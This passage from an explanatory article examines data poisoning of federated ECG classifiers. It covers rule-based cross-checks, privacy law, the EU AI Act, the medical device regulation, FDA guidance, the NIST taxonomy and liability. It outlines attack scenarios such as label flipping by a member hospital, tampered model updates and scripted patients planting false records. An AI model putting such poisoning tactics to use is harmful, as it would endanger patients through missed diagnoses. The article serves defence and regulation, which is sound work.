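Their design proposal suits ECGs better. They describe Dynasmile, an orthodontic program that reduces a video to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements, which makes impossible results easy to spot. An ECG program could likewise measure the gaps between beats and look for P waves separately from the classifier. If the classifier labels the rhythm normal but the gaps vary widely and P waves are absent, the program would send the ECG to a doctor. Manufacturers could write these rules by hand, so poisoned training data wouldn't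 affect them, though noise would cause some false alerts.

### Does privacy law protect the attacker?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can hinder the search for poisoned records. Finding a coordinated attack may require comparing patients across institutions. The laws restrict such comparisons, and hospitals tend to avoid them for fear of breaking the rules. An earlier version of the paper, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), went further, suggesting that the laws "paradoxically might shield attackers from detection".

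The journal version concedes that both laws allow processing for healthcare operations and legitimate security purposes, and calls the difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". The legal texts support this milder position. HIPAA lets a hospital disclose records to a manufacturer for work on the quality, safety or effectiveness of an FDA-regulated product. GDPR allows the use of health data to ensure high standards of safety for medical devices, if EU or national law provides a legal basis and safeguards.

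The paper also overstates a GDPR restriction when it says that automated pattern analysis with legal or other significant effects requires explicit consent. Article 22, the provision it cites, concerns decisions about a person that a machine makes alone. A program that flags a doubtful training label for a cardiologist makes no such decision about the patient.

The legal argument is most convincing for a scenario in which 200 to 500 paid participants visit clinics with scripted symptoms and so put false histories into genuine medical records. Investigators would have to compare patients to find that pattern. In an ECG federation, by contrast, each hospital can check its own labels against its own reports and share only the number of mismatches. The main obstacle to tracing a bad update is secure aggregation. GDPR requires protection suited to the risk but doesn't prescribe that method, so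 using it is a design choice.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends a legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias, so that it covers organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as hospitals, as well as those that build them. Any such use of data must be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. A hospital could rely on this to check whether a model misses more arrhythmias in one ethnic group, which might also expose an attack on that group. The legal basis doesn't cover a general search for poisoned data.

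### The EU rules

The EU's medical device regulation already applies to ECG classifiers. Software that informs a diagnosis normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine the manufacturer's quality system and evidence. Manufacturers must follow the state of the art in developing the software, including in risk management and information security, and monitor it after sale. They generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. None of these duties is specific to poisoning, but a manufacturer that trains through a federation would almost certainly have to cover it in a proper risk analysis.

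Hospitals that build a device for their own use have a partial exemption, but they may not transfer the device to another legal entity. The exemption is therefore poorly suited to a model that several independent hospitals train and share. Building the model in-house wouldn't make it safer. Abtahi and colleagues point out that insiders can poison such a model just as easily, and that hospitals usually have smaller security teams than large vendors.

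Article 15 of the AI Act adds more specific duties. It requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". Abtahi and colleagues are right that the Act doesn't specifically require adversarial testing, since Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark. But it would be hard to show that a measure works without testing it.

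The wording of Article 15 doesn't fully fit federated learning. Label flipping at a hospital is plainly manipulation of training data. But the article uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, and an altered update isn't obviously a pre-trained component. Its general duty of resilience concerns "unauthorised third parties", while a member hospital has permission to send updates. A court would probably read the list of attacks broadly, but a manufacturer shouldn't have to depend on that. A technical standard could settle the question.

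These duties don't yet bind makers of ECG software. The amended *Article 113* sets 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in products covered by EU safety law, a year later than originally planned. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among those products. Under the Act's transitional rules, the duties generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards that would help manufacturers comply, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still in development.

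The rules could change again before 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to a separate part of the AI Act, where AI requirements apply mainly through machinery law. The Omnibus did not move medical devices, but the European Union gave the Commission power to limit AI Act requirements where product law offers equal protection.

The EU is separately reforming its medical device rules. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal of December 2025, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent assessments could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such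 assessments, but the two changes do reinforce each other, because an AI medical device counts as high-risk under the Act only if it needs a third-party assessment. Software that no longer needed one would therefore also be exempt from Article 15.

Abtahi and colleagues also want the European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health data among 27 countries, to require robust aggregation and security tests for vendors. They calculate that three to five compromised countries would make up 11% to 19% of participants in a model trained across the whole system. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt important implementing rules, which could include these requirements. However, the system doesn't depend on federated learning, and its standard route is to let approved researchers analyse records inside secure computing environments.

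### The US rules and NIST's taxonomy

Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. The list covers code, so it wouldn't show which hospitals trained the model. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days. Under that rule, they don't have to report a poisoned update that the server catches before release. Abtahi and colleagues therefore propose a separate system for reporting suspected manipulation.

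FDA guidance is advisory, even in final form. The agency's 2025 cybersecurity guidance recommends threat modelling and security testing for devices in general. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider. It also recommends using test data independent of the training data and reporting results by patient subgroup. Abtahi and colleagues describe the existing framework as focused on performance drift, which is a fair account of its emphasis but omits the draft's mention of data poisoning.

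Hospitals may want to retrain a federated model regularly, which makes planning for changes particularly important. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release updates within it without a new application. These plans are optional, contrary to Abtahi and colleagues' statement that FDA guidance requires them.

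A useful plan for an ECG federation would set a minimum sensitivity for each diagnosis and stop the release if any result fell below it. It should also state whether a new hospital may join without a fresh review, because a new member changes who can influence the model even if the software stays the same.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy isn't binding. It gives manufacturers and regulators a shared vocabulary for attacks and countermeasures, but doesn't set a standard that models must meet. A manufacturer could use it to tell the FDA exactly which attacks it had tested the model against, such as label flipping by one hospital, and which it had not. This would be much more informative than claiming that the model is "robust to poisoning".

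### Who answers for another hospital's update?

Suppose a patient at hospital A has a stroke after the software misses atrial fibrillation, and investigators trace the error to false labels at hospital B. Hospital A and its doctor may be liable if they were negligent, for example by ignoring a clear arrhythmia on the trace. They would have a better defence if the software had cleared a two-week recording that no doctor was expected to read. Hospital B has no direct relationship with the patient, who might struggle to prove that B owed a duty of care.

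In the EU, a harmed patient would most likely sue the manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer's liability to the patient isn't reduced if a third party, such as hospital B, contributed to the harm.

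Liability is less clear if the hospitals built the model themselves. Each hospital might count as a manufacturer, or only the institution that ran the server and released the model might. An update might count as a component, which could make hospital B directly liable. The directive wasn't written with federated learning in mind, and courts haven't settled the point. In the United States, state law governs most such claims, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

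A manufacturer that has paid the patient can try to recover the money from hospital B under its contract with the hospital. It would need B's updates, the training logs and the original labels as evidence. If secure aggregation has hidden the updates, the manufacturer may be unable to show which hospital caused the error. The members could agree in advance to share untraceable losses in proportion to their weights in the average. A hospital that exaggerated its record count to gain half the weight would then bear half of those losses.
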